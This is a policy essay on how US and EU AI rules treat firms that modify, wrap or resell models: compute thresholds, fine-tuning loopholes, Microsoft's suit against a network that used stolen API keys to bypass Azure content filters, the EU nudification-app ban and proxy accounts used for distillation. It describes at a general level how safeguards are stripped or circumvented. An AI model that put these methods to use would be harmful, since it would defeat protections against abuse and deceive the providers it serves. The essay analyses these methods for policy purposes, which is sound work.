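California's pistol law put the burden on the manufacturer instead of on whoever fits the switch. The first American rules for advanced AI models similarly focused on the original developer, since only a handful of companies can train such a model, while thousands can alter one once it is available. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a firm that fine-tunes another company's model can improve its capabilities or damage its safety features, which can make the rules on the original developer ineffective.

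Legislators have tried to cover modified models from the start. The hard part is deciding how much alteration turns an old model into a new one, and most legislators have based the answer on an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute usually produces a more capable model, so a law can set a threshold and regulate the models above it.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no known model had reached by the end of 2024. The order left unclear whether later fine-tuning counted towards the total. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

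### SB 1047 and "covered model derivatives"

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024, addressed modified models more fully. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the bill's definitions. A "covered model" was one that a developer had trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model.

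Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", a category that included copies fine-tuned with less compute, altered by other means, or combined with other software, and even unmodified copies. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill defined "post-training modification" to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model". The definition set no minimum amount of compute, so it would have covered an alteration that removed a model's refusals even if it took very little compute.

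The bill required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or enable a catastrophe. It put almost no duties on the people who made the derivatives. This would have been demanding but feasible for a developer that kept its weights private. A developer that published its weights would have had to anticipate changes by strangers, which it could not see or stop.

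SB 1047 also had a gap just below its compute threshold. Fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already a covered model. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, and apparently stayed outside the law with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

Legislators had considered a test that would have been harder to game. A draft from May 2024 also covered any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. They replaced this with fixed numbers for compute and cost. Newsom then objected to those numbers, asking in his veto message whether the state should regulate by cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

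### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to publish information about their most advanced models and report serious incidents. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, but the codified text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for any later fine-tuning or other material change that "the developer" makes to an earlier model. This closes the gap shown in the last example. With its total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, that model is a "frontier model" in California today.

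The law is less clear when one company does the original training and another modifies the model. The definition counts the compute used for both, but it refers to modifications by "the developer" without specifying which developer. A separate definition limits a "frontier developer" to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The better reading is probably that a company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model has not itself used 10^26, and so has no obligations as a frontier developer. A company that adds 10^22 operations is even further below the threshold.

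SB 53 also requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of its model. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) define for themselves when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a new report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). They must publish their criteria, so outsiders can at least criticise them. But the duty covers only versions that the frontier developer releases, so a modified copy from an outside firm does not trigger it.

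New York came closer to covering derived models, but then narrowed its law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, counted a model as a frontier model if someone had distilled it from another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on the compute (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, she signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rewrite removed distilled models from the definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

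That deletion mattered less than it seems, because the original duties applied only to a "large developer", and a company had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models to qualify. A company that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have produced a frontier model but had no duties. The clause would mainly have covered smaller models that large developers distilled from their own big ones.

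Two other deletions matter more for intermediaries. The 2025 text required large developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model, or combine it with other software, in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. It also made "unauthorized use of a frontier model" a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of such harm, which might have covered some cases of unauthorised resale. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has a narrower list of reportable incidents. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modification of them, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and an unauthorised reseller normally does neither.

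The amended RAISE Act uses the same compute formula as SB 53, including the words "the developer". Hochul evidently expected outsiders to modify frontier models. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that when a developer reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified, it may describe the limits of its own knowledge. The developer therefore still files the report, even though the modifier probably knows more about the incident.

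Both laws may also face a federal challenge. The Justice Department announced an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, and the law firm Alston & Bird thought suits against state AI laws, including RAISE, might soon follow.

### The EU's rules for systems and models

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act places most duties on the "provider" of each, and a company can become a provider by modifying someone else's model or system.

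Whether someone who modifies an AI system becomes its provider depends mainly on the product's use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a third party may become the new provider if its modification results in a high-risk system. High-risk uses include recruitment, so a company that turned a general chatbot into a recruitment tool could take on a provider's duties without retraining anything. CERRE adds that the intended purpose of a general-purpose system is harder to discern, which makes the rule harder to apply to the products that people adapt most.

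These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps. Once the high-risk rules apply, they may not cover a chatbot whose seller has removed its refusals and offers it for general conversation, since removing a safeguard does not by itself give a product a high-risk use.

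Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act mentions that fine-tuning may create a new model but does not specify when, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also noted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, addressed this on July 18, 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a modifier counts as a new provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such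 a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Under a fixed threshold, modifying a large model would have been more likely to cross it than modifying a small one. The Commission expected modifications above one third to change a model noticeably and involve substantial new data, which would justify new documentation and a new copyright policy. It conceded that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and described the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

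A modifier above the threshold must document only its own changes and training data, not the original developer's. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of safety duties.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's threshold would be a third of that, or about 1.7 × 10^25. If another company then fine-tuned the model with 10^22 operations, it would use 0.02% of the original compute. It could repeat that fine-tuning more than 1,600 times before reaching the threshold.

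The guidelines include a rule of thumb for converting compute into data: the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). If this model has 200 billion parameters, the amounts are as follows:

| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
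| Original training | 42 trillion | 5 × 10^25 | 100% |
| Commission's one-third line | 14 trillion | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33% |
| The company's fine-tune | 8 billion | 10^22 | 0.02% |
| A fine-tune on about a hundred novels' worth of text | 10 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.00002% |

None of these figures depends on what the training text contains. Training on ten million tokens of insurance letters uses the same compute as training on ten million tokens of helpful answers to dangerous questions, although the letters would teach the model a house style and the answers might remove its refusals.

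The threshold changes if the company does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, it becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is a fifth of the true figure in this example, but the fine-tune of 10^22 operations is still only 0.3% of it. For other general-purpose models, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23, and the same fine-tune would be 30% of it. A company that modifies a small model of unknown origin therefore has some reason to track how much compute it uses.

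Fine-tuning usually takes well under one third of the compute used to train the original model. Pistillo and Villalobos put the typical figure at under 1%, and sometimes under 0.01%. They also acknowledged that small amounts can matter, citing a technique that drastically improved a model's performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

### Duties below the line

The AI Act can still apply to a modifier below the one-third threshold. If the modifier builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, it may be the provider of the resulting system and have the duties that apply to that kind of system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the model provider's duties as specific to its role, which is to give system providers the information they need to meet their own duties. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so they don't protect modifiers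 from other EU laws, including those on liability. New York's law also leaves all other legal duties in place.

The original provider remains responsible for its model throughout the model's life, including after release. Releasing a model with systemic risk for free does not exempt the provider. The Commission treats those who make large modifications as providers partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of at least some smaller changes. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk would then have to consider, before release, how easily others could remove its safeguards.

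When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, it may not be clear who the modifier is. The guidelines leave this to be decided case by case and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the developer is considered the modifier, the result still counts as the same model and the developer's existing duties continue. That seems sensible, because a developer that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data and test the result.

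Modifiers also cannot fully rely on the one-third figure, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could decide that a tiny fine-tune that strips a model's safeguards causes a "significant change" in systemic risk. The general test would support that reading, and the compute figure is only indicative. The modifier would quote the guidelines in response, much as Slide Fire's customers could quote ATF's letters. Unlike ATF, which sent private letters to inventors, the Commission has published its view and warned that it may change.

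### Four ways to stay under a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission's guidelines and were mainly concerned with a different kind of evasion, in which a developer tries to get a powerful model without crossing the regulatory threshold. They examined four techniques and proposed a remedy for each.

| Technique | Estimated saving | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is below the threshold | Not estimated | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
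| Reusing a model to train another, as in distillation | Up to about tenfold | Regulate the new model if its teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a trained model by adding untrained parameters | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
| Using more compute for each answer | About a hundredfold in training, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Convert the extra compute into its training equivalent and add it |

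Pistillo and Villalobos derived the 15% figure from test loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). Using data from a 2022 study of language-model training, they put the random variation in that loss at about 1%, so an improvement must be about 2% or more to be clearly real. Loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15, so cutting it by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute. They rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

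By the same formula, the Commission's one-third threshold corresponds to an improvement of about 4%. Both figures are defensible as tests of whether a model has become generally more capable, but not of whether it has lost its safeguards, because a model can stop refusing dangerous requests without predicting text any better. Pistillo and Villalobos set their threshold partly to exempt ordinary fine-tuning. They counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models on one popular website and thought tracking them all would be impractical. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a 15% threshold would affect only organisations able to spend $15 million on modifying it.

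Their evidence on distillation is looser. The savings they cite range from 60% in one comparison to fiftyfold in another, and some are savings in model size, not training compute. Tenfold is a reasonable round number for the upper range but too high for many models. The most worrying case they describe is a developer that trains a very large model, never releases it, and sells a distilled version that falls below the threshold. Their first remedy handles this well if regulators can find out about the unreleased larger model.

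The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, say that a provider distilling a model need not count the compute used to train the parent model. The provider must count the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but this will usually be far smaller. The guidelines are stricter on expansion, in which a developer builds existing weights into a new model. The compute behind those weights counts too, so developers cannot avoid the EU threshold by training a model in two stages. Expansion can still produce a more capable model for the same total compute.

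The fourth technique is the most relevant to wrappers. A program can request a thousand attempts at a coding problem from a model and keep the best. In one test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, this improved performance by as much as training with over 100 times the compute. Under their remedy, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run at a thousand times the usual compute per answer would count as one trained with 10^26, well above the EU threshold. But a wrapper company that the developer has never dealt with may decide how many attempts to request, and the proposal does not settle which of the two should then be responsible. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubted that this kind of evasion would be common, because it makes every answer more expensive.

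### Compute as a legal trigger

Compute has advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A company that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training is not finished. By contrast, Bill Akins had to build his device and send it to ATF to get an answer, which the agency later changed. Two engineers with the same records should also arrive at roughly the same number, whereas federal judges spent five years disagreeing about the meaning of "a single function of the trigger".

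A high threshold also exempts people who could not reasonably comply, such as a student who fine-tunes a model at home. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 operations, which is few enough for a regulator to track.

The 10^25 threshold becomes outdated quickly, though. Those who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the threshold might soon stop serving its purpose. Legislators can let regulators update a threshold, as the AI Act does, but this only helps with general capability. Raising the threshold to keep up with new models would leave small modifications even further below it.

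Developers can also design around a published compute threshold. ATF's reliance on springs encouraged inventors to build bump stocks without them, and developers could similarly stay under the threshold by getting the same capability from fewer operations. Unlike leaving out a spring, using less compute is something developers already want to do to save money, so a regulator would struggle to tell evasion from ordinary engineering.

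Models that keep learning after release would cause a deeper problem. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, noted that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, but that several were trying. Such a model might acquire a dangerous ability or lose a safeguard while a customer is using it. Tests before release would not detect these changes, and each user could eventually have a different model.

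The one-third rule would be almost useless here. If a customer's copy of the model in the worked example were trained on a hundred novels' worth of text every day, its behaviour could change within a week, but the training would take about 3,800 years to use a third of the original compute.

Wilf-Townsend describes an insurance agent who uses a specialised wrapper. The developer took effective precautions against racial discrimination, but the wrapper company retrained the model for insurance work, and the agent's everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able to detect it, and the developer, who understands the risk best, no longer controls the model. The wrapper company is perhaps the most natural party to hold liable, since it chose to adapt a general tool to an industry with known risks, though Wilf-Townsend leaves the question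 open.

He expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, which would expose much of what users do with them. Regulators could instead restrict how developers allow their models to change, which would put the burden back on the few companies that train them. That could work while the developer hosts every copy, but would be much harder to enforce once customers run the models on their own machines.

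## 2024 to 2026: AI intermediaries that restore restricted behaviour or access

An intermediary can undo a developer's restrictions without training a model, in which case a threshold based on training compute doesn't cover it. Microsoft found such a group selling access to AI models on Microsoft's servers, and sued it under laws that Congress and the courts had made to deal with hacking, piracy and racketeering.

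### Microsoft's case against a reseller network

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court kept the complaint sealed until January 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. By February Microsoft had named four of them, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and restated its case in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Nearly everything public about the group comes from Microsoft, so the following account relies on its allegations.

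The group targeted the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Each customer identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Customers agree not to work around technical limits and not to rent or lend the service to others. Microsoft's filters check requests and results for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm material, and a separate system looks for patterns of abuse. Customers can adjust some filters, but only customers Microsoft has approved get full control of them, and they must still follow the content rules.

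Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often at different service levels and prices, with instructions for making prohibited images. The network used keys that paying Microsoft customers had left publicly exposed online, and the images were charged to those customers' balances.

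Microsoft said the network produced thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Of the seven users it sued, Microsoft alleged that four had made such images, while the other three had gained access unlawfully but did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. The network therefore sold both weaker filters and access to a model that someone else was paying for, and some customers apparently wanted only the access.

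Microsoft made seven claims:

| Legal basis | What Microsoft alleged |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering its computers without authorisation |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), ban on circumvention | Getting past the keys and filters that control access to its copyrighted software |
| DMCA, ban on trafficking | Supplying technology and services designed primarily for that purpose |
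| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Distributing images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source |
| Racketeering law (RICO) | Running an enterprise through repeated fraud |
| Virginia law on trespass to property | Burdening its computers |
| Virginia law on interference with contracts | Draining accounts that its customers had paid for |

None of these laws mentions AI. Law360's docket page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), lists the nature of the suit as "Trademark", which suggests that the existing categories fit loosely.

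The computer-fraud claim is the most straightforward, because the defendants allegedly used stolen keys. It would be much harder to bring against a wrapper company that pays for its own account and then misuses it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by searching a licence-plate database in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database. A paying customer who breaks Microsoft's content rules seems to be in a similar position, since it is also entitled to use the service. Microsoft could close the customer's account and sue for breach of contract, but any further legal action would probably need a basis other than the Act.

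Microsoft's copyright claims rest on the DMCA, which Congress passed in 1998, largely to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films and music. One provision bans getting past a lock, and another, aimed at intermediaries, bans supplying the tools to do it. Microsoft argued that its filtering software is itself a creative work, built on "a multitude of nuanced artistic and safety considerations", and that the defendants reached parts of it that should have been closed to them. If a court accepted this argument, it could cover a paying customer who defeats the filters as well as a thief. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It asked for the same amount again for trafficking in the tools.

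But Microsoft's DMCA argument is strained. The defendants wanted pictures and had no obvious interest in Microsoft's code. A court could reasonably find that a content filter controls what a program produces, not who can access a copyrighted work. In 2004, two federal appeals courts refused to let manufacturers use the DMCA against makers of compatible printer cartridges and garage-door remotes, partly because copyright had little to do with what the manufacturers were trying to protect. Microsoft has a more sympathetic motive but faces a similar legal difficulty.

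The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. After the seizure, members speculated in their online channels about one another's identities, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame their own associates. One informant said that a proxy, which relays users' requests to the real service, had more than 3,500 users, but nobody appears to have checked that figure.

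This quarrelling is evidence that the group was frightened in January 2025, but not necessarily of the powerful deterrent Microsoft described. According to the complaint, the defendants used the stolen keys from at least July to September 2024 and would have continued if Microsoft had not cancelled and replaced them. Microsoft did this three months before it sued. The lawsuit did help Microsoft identify some of the people involved, which replacing the keys could not have done.

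The case seems not to have led much further. Microsoft dropped its claims against one defendant, in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said in February 2025 that it was preparing referrals to police in several countries. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations that runs to June 2026, describes the seizure but mentions no judgment, damages or arrests. The list does mention prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria that followed two other Microsoft cases, so it would probably have included a conviction in this case if there had been one.

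### The EU ban on nudification apps

The images Microsoft complained of included sexual pictures of real people. Nudification apps specialise in these. A user uploads an ordinary photograph, and the app generates a realistic nude image of that person. The EU's AI Act has banned these apps since December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

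Legislators meant the EU's ban on AI "nudifier" apps to reach beyond a few disreputable apps. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), the ban followed worldwide outrage over non-consensual nudes that people had made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. A ban limited to apps built for undressing people would not have covered Grok, which is a general-purpose product, while a ban on everything capable of producing such pictures would have covered most image generators.

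The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. "Material" includes pictures, video and audio. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, but exempts people with a legal right to handle it, such as police investigators and those testing whether a system complies.

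The definition excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies and pictures of no specific person. Virtual fitting rooms are allowed if they expose nothing intimate. The ban doesn't cover edits to an existing intimate picture that change only the background or contrast, but it does cover edits that expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

A provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, breaks the ban if it supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the ban if it supplies a general system from which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and fails to include reasonable safeguards against it. A deployer, which is an organisation or professional that uses a system, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the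 material. For example, an advertising agency does not break the ban if it draws landscapes with a badly protected image generator or produces a prohibited image by accident.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph is therefore not breaking this ban, although the company that supplied the app may be. Legislators left such cases to criminal law and to victims' remedies under national law.

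The penalties are the highest in the Act. Jarovsky (2026) explained in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### General tools and foreseeable misuse

For general tools, whether the ban applies depends on which safeguards count as reasonable and adequate. The recital explaining the ban (recitals guide interpretation but are not binding) lists examples: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Under the recital, providers should also keep up with the state of the art and show that their measures prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They should plan for foreseeable attempts to get round those measures and respond to reports of successful ones.

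This is a duty of care, and lawyers will argue over whether a provider has met it, as they argue over whether a shopkeeper should have mopped a floor. But a provider can't escape it by renaming the product or leaving out one component, which is a large advantage over a list of banned products. As the state of the art advances, a filter that was adequate in 2026 may also become inadequate by 2028 without any change to the law.

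The prohibition applies most clearly to intermediaries that sell a finished product. If a company builds an undressing app on an image model that someone else developed, the app is an AI system with a prohibited purpose, and the company is its provider. This is true whether or not the company altered the model, and regardless of how much compute it used, so the Commission's guideline of one-third of the original compute is irrelevant. If the company instead advertises a general image editor "without limits", it can deny any prohibited purpose, but it would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and its advertising would make that difficult.

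The original developer's position is less certain. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot prevent others from doing it. The ban allows for this in two ways. The prohibited outcome must be obtainable without "significant technical modification", and the duty to correct misuse takes account of how the provider released the system, including as open source. Neither the ban nor the recital defines how much modification is significant. If it is measured by compute, a brief round of training is a tiny modification, and developers of open-weight image generators must anticipate it and build in some protection. If it is measured by the change in the model's behaviour, the same training is significant, and developers are responsible only for the model as they released it.

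The ban is also hard to apply to people who alter a model and only post the new weights. It covers AI systems, including open-source ones, but not models as such, and a file of weights with no interface may not count as a system. Even if it did, a person who uploaded it under a false name would be hard to fine. Anyone who builds an app around the file is plainly covered.

Guidelines from the Commission may settle some of this. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft the day the ban took effect and will take comments until January 8, 2027, according to the Swedish technology news site Techkoll (*EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). Providers have therefore had to comply without final guidelines for at least the first month.

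Finding the apps' operators may be harder than interpreting the text. For *Targeted and Ignored*, an audit published in October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. But many of the matches were old search listings whose content was gone or may never have existed. Manipulated images were live for eight members, all women.

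Twenty-two members appeared on what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography or official portrait. This figure is more relevant to a law about intermediaries, because the owner of a gateway site need not supply or use any AI system, only send customers to someone who does. It is not obvious that the ban covers such owners. Shultz and colleagues want the rules extended to gateway sites and to the misuse of open-weight models, and want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to have duties too. They point out that most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites. A fine of 7% of turnover is serious for a company like the one behind Grok, but not for an anonymous site with no assets in Europe. Such a site still depends on companies that can be found, because it needs a domain name and a way to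 take payment.

### Limits based on ownership

The nudification ban restricts what a system will do, no matter who uses it. Developers also restrict who can be a customer, and some of the largest disputes have been over those restrictions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not sell them in China and several other countries. Its terms had long excluded these places, but a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, and open an account there. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by excluding any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic argued that such firms could be forced to share data or cooperate with their home governments' intelligence services, and that they could use its models to advance rival AI systems.

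A majority-ownership test takes some work to apply. If a company in Beijing owns 60% of a Singapore firm, and that firm owns 60% of a third one in Dublin, the Beijing company has majority control at each step but only a 36% financial interest in the Dublin firm. Whether it "indirectly" owns more than half depends on whether one counts control or financial interest. In a joint venture split exactly in half, neither partner owns a majority. Anthropic could still refuse to serve the Dublin firm or the joint venture, because it described its concern as control. As a private company, it does not have to persuade a judge that its reading of its own policy is the best one.

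The rule depends on who owns the customer, not on how the customer uses the model. A Chinese-owned firm in Dublin cannot use the model even for help with its payroll, while a German-owned firm next door can. But a customer can hide its owners by using an account in someone else's name.

### Proxy accounts and distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were using the answers for distillation.

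That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks, so a single account would not look unusual. According to Anthropic, the companies used commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude and other models, and one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic closed an account, the network could replace it.

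Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has campaigned for tighter controls on China's access to AI chips, so it had reasons to publicise the episode. It based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and information from other firms, most of which outsiders can't examine. It is easier to believe that large unauthorised resellers exist than to believe the exact totals, since anyone can find such services advertised.

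Anthropic responded by building detection systems, sharing technical information with other developers and cloud companies, and tightening checks on the types of account that were easiest to obtain, such as those for education and research. These measures raise the price of proxy access but can't retrieve answers already collected. A company that loses a proxy account loses its use of Claude but keeps any model it has trained in the meantime.

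Distillation also complicates the idea of restricted access. Many of the 16 million exchanges were presumably harmless on their own, involving, say, code or multi-step reasoning, and Anthropic would have answered them for an eligible customer. Anthropic objected to who was asking, how many questions they asked and what they did with the answers. A filter that checks each answer for danger would have let most of them through.

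### Releases to vetted users

Developers have begun to limit both the behaviour of models that are unusually good at hacking and access to them. A tool that finds security flaws helps a company repair its software and a criminal break into it, and both may make the same request, word for word. The developer therefore has to decide whether to allow it based on who the user is.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a group of large technology and security companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before similar models became common. In February OpenAI had introduced a less exclusive programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for their staff,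 to get help with security work that OpenAI's models might otherwise restrict.

People outside Anthropic's arrangement gained access almost at once. Bloomberg reported later in April that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission, helped by the access one of them had through work for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

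The people involved reportedly wanted to try out a new model and did not use it for attacks. Anthropic had chosen its customers with great care, but contractors who test or support a model also have access to it. They are intermediaries too, though not resellers, and a rule about who may buy a model covers them only if it also covers who may handle it. In the Microsoft case, the weak point was similarly a legitimate customer's key, and neither leak required anyone to alter a model.

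### Renting chips and models from abroad

So far these are private rules, which developers enforce by closing accounts. The US government also restricts access to AI, mainly through export controls on advanced chips, but intermediaries can lawfully use a gap in those controls.

Export law applies to the export, re-export and transfer of items. A Chinese company that buys restricted chips and ships them to Shanghai needs a licence, which it is unlikely to get. If it rents time on the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia, only data crosses a border. The Commerce Department has long treated the sale of computing capacity as a service, which these controls do not generally cover. But in May 2025 the department warned that a cloud provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer from China will use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence,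 though a provider that doesn't ask what its customer is doing will seldom know this.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reseller provision mattered most for intermediaries, because customers could otherwise easily avoid the identity check by buying through a reseller.

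The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had called for the reports on model training. Trump himself had signed the other order, which called for the identity checks, on the last full day of his first term. The identity checks therefore had a stronger legal basis than the reports and were more likely to appeal to the new administration.

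The rule would only have collected information. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by adding remote access to the activities that Commerce may control. The department could then require a licence before a foreign company used restricted chips over the internet, as it already can before the company imports them. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The margin suggests that few members were willing to defend the gap. The House had also passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

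The bill would leave Commerce to decide how to use the power it grants. Someone in Shanghai who asks an American chatbot for a recipe is technically using advanced chips remotely, so Commerce would presumably target customers who rent enough chips to train a model, and would have to say how many that is. Such a threshold would do little about distillation through 24,000 small accounts, because each account uses a model that is already running and rents no chips directly.

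### Removing the capability in training

All of these measures are meant to keep people from using a capability the model already has. A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning such a capability.

Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic had accused, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights in November, so most of the remaining protection comes from what it did during training.

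Moonshot's removal cut the new model's improvement by about a sixth. The previous model had scored 33%, and the new one gained 48 percentage points instead of the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. The effect was probably this small because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program and work out why it fails has learned much of what it needs to break into one, and no developer wants to remove that ability. A score on one test is also only a rough guide to what the model could do in a real attack.

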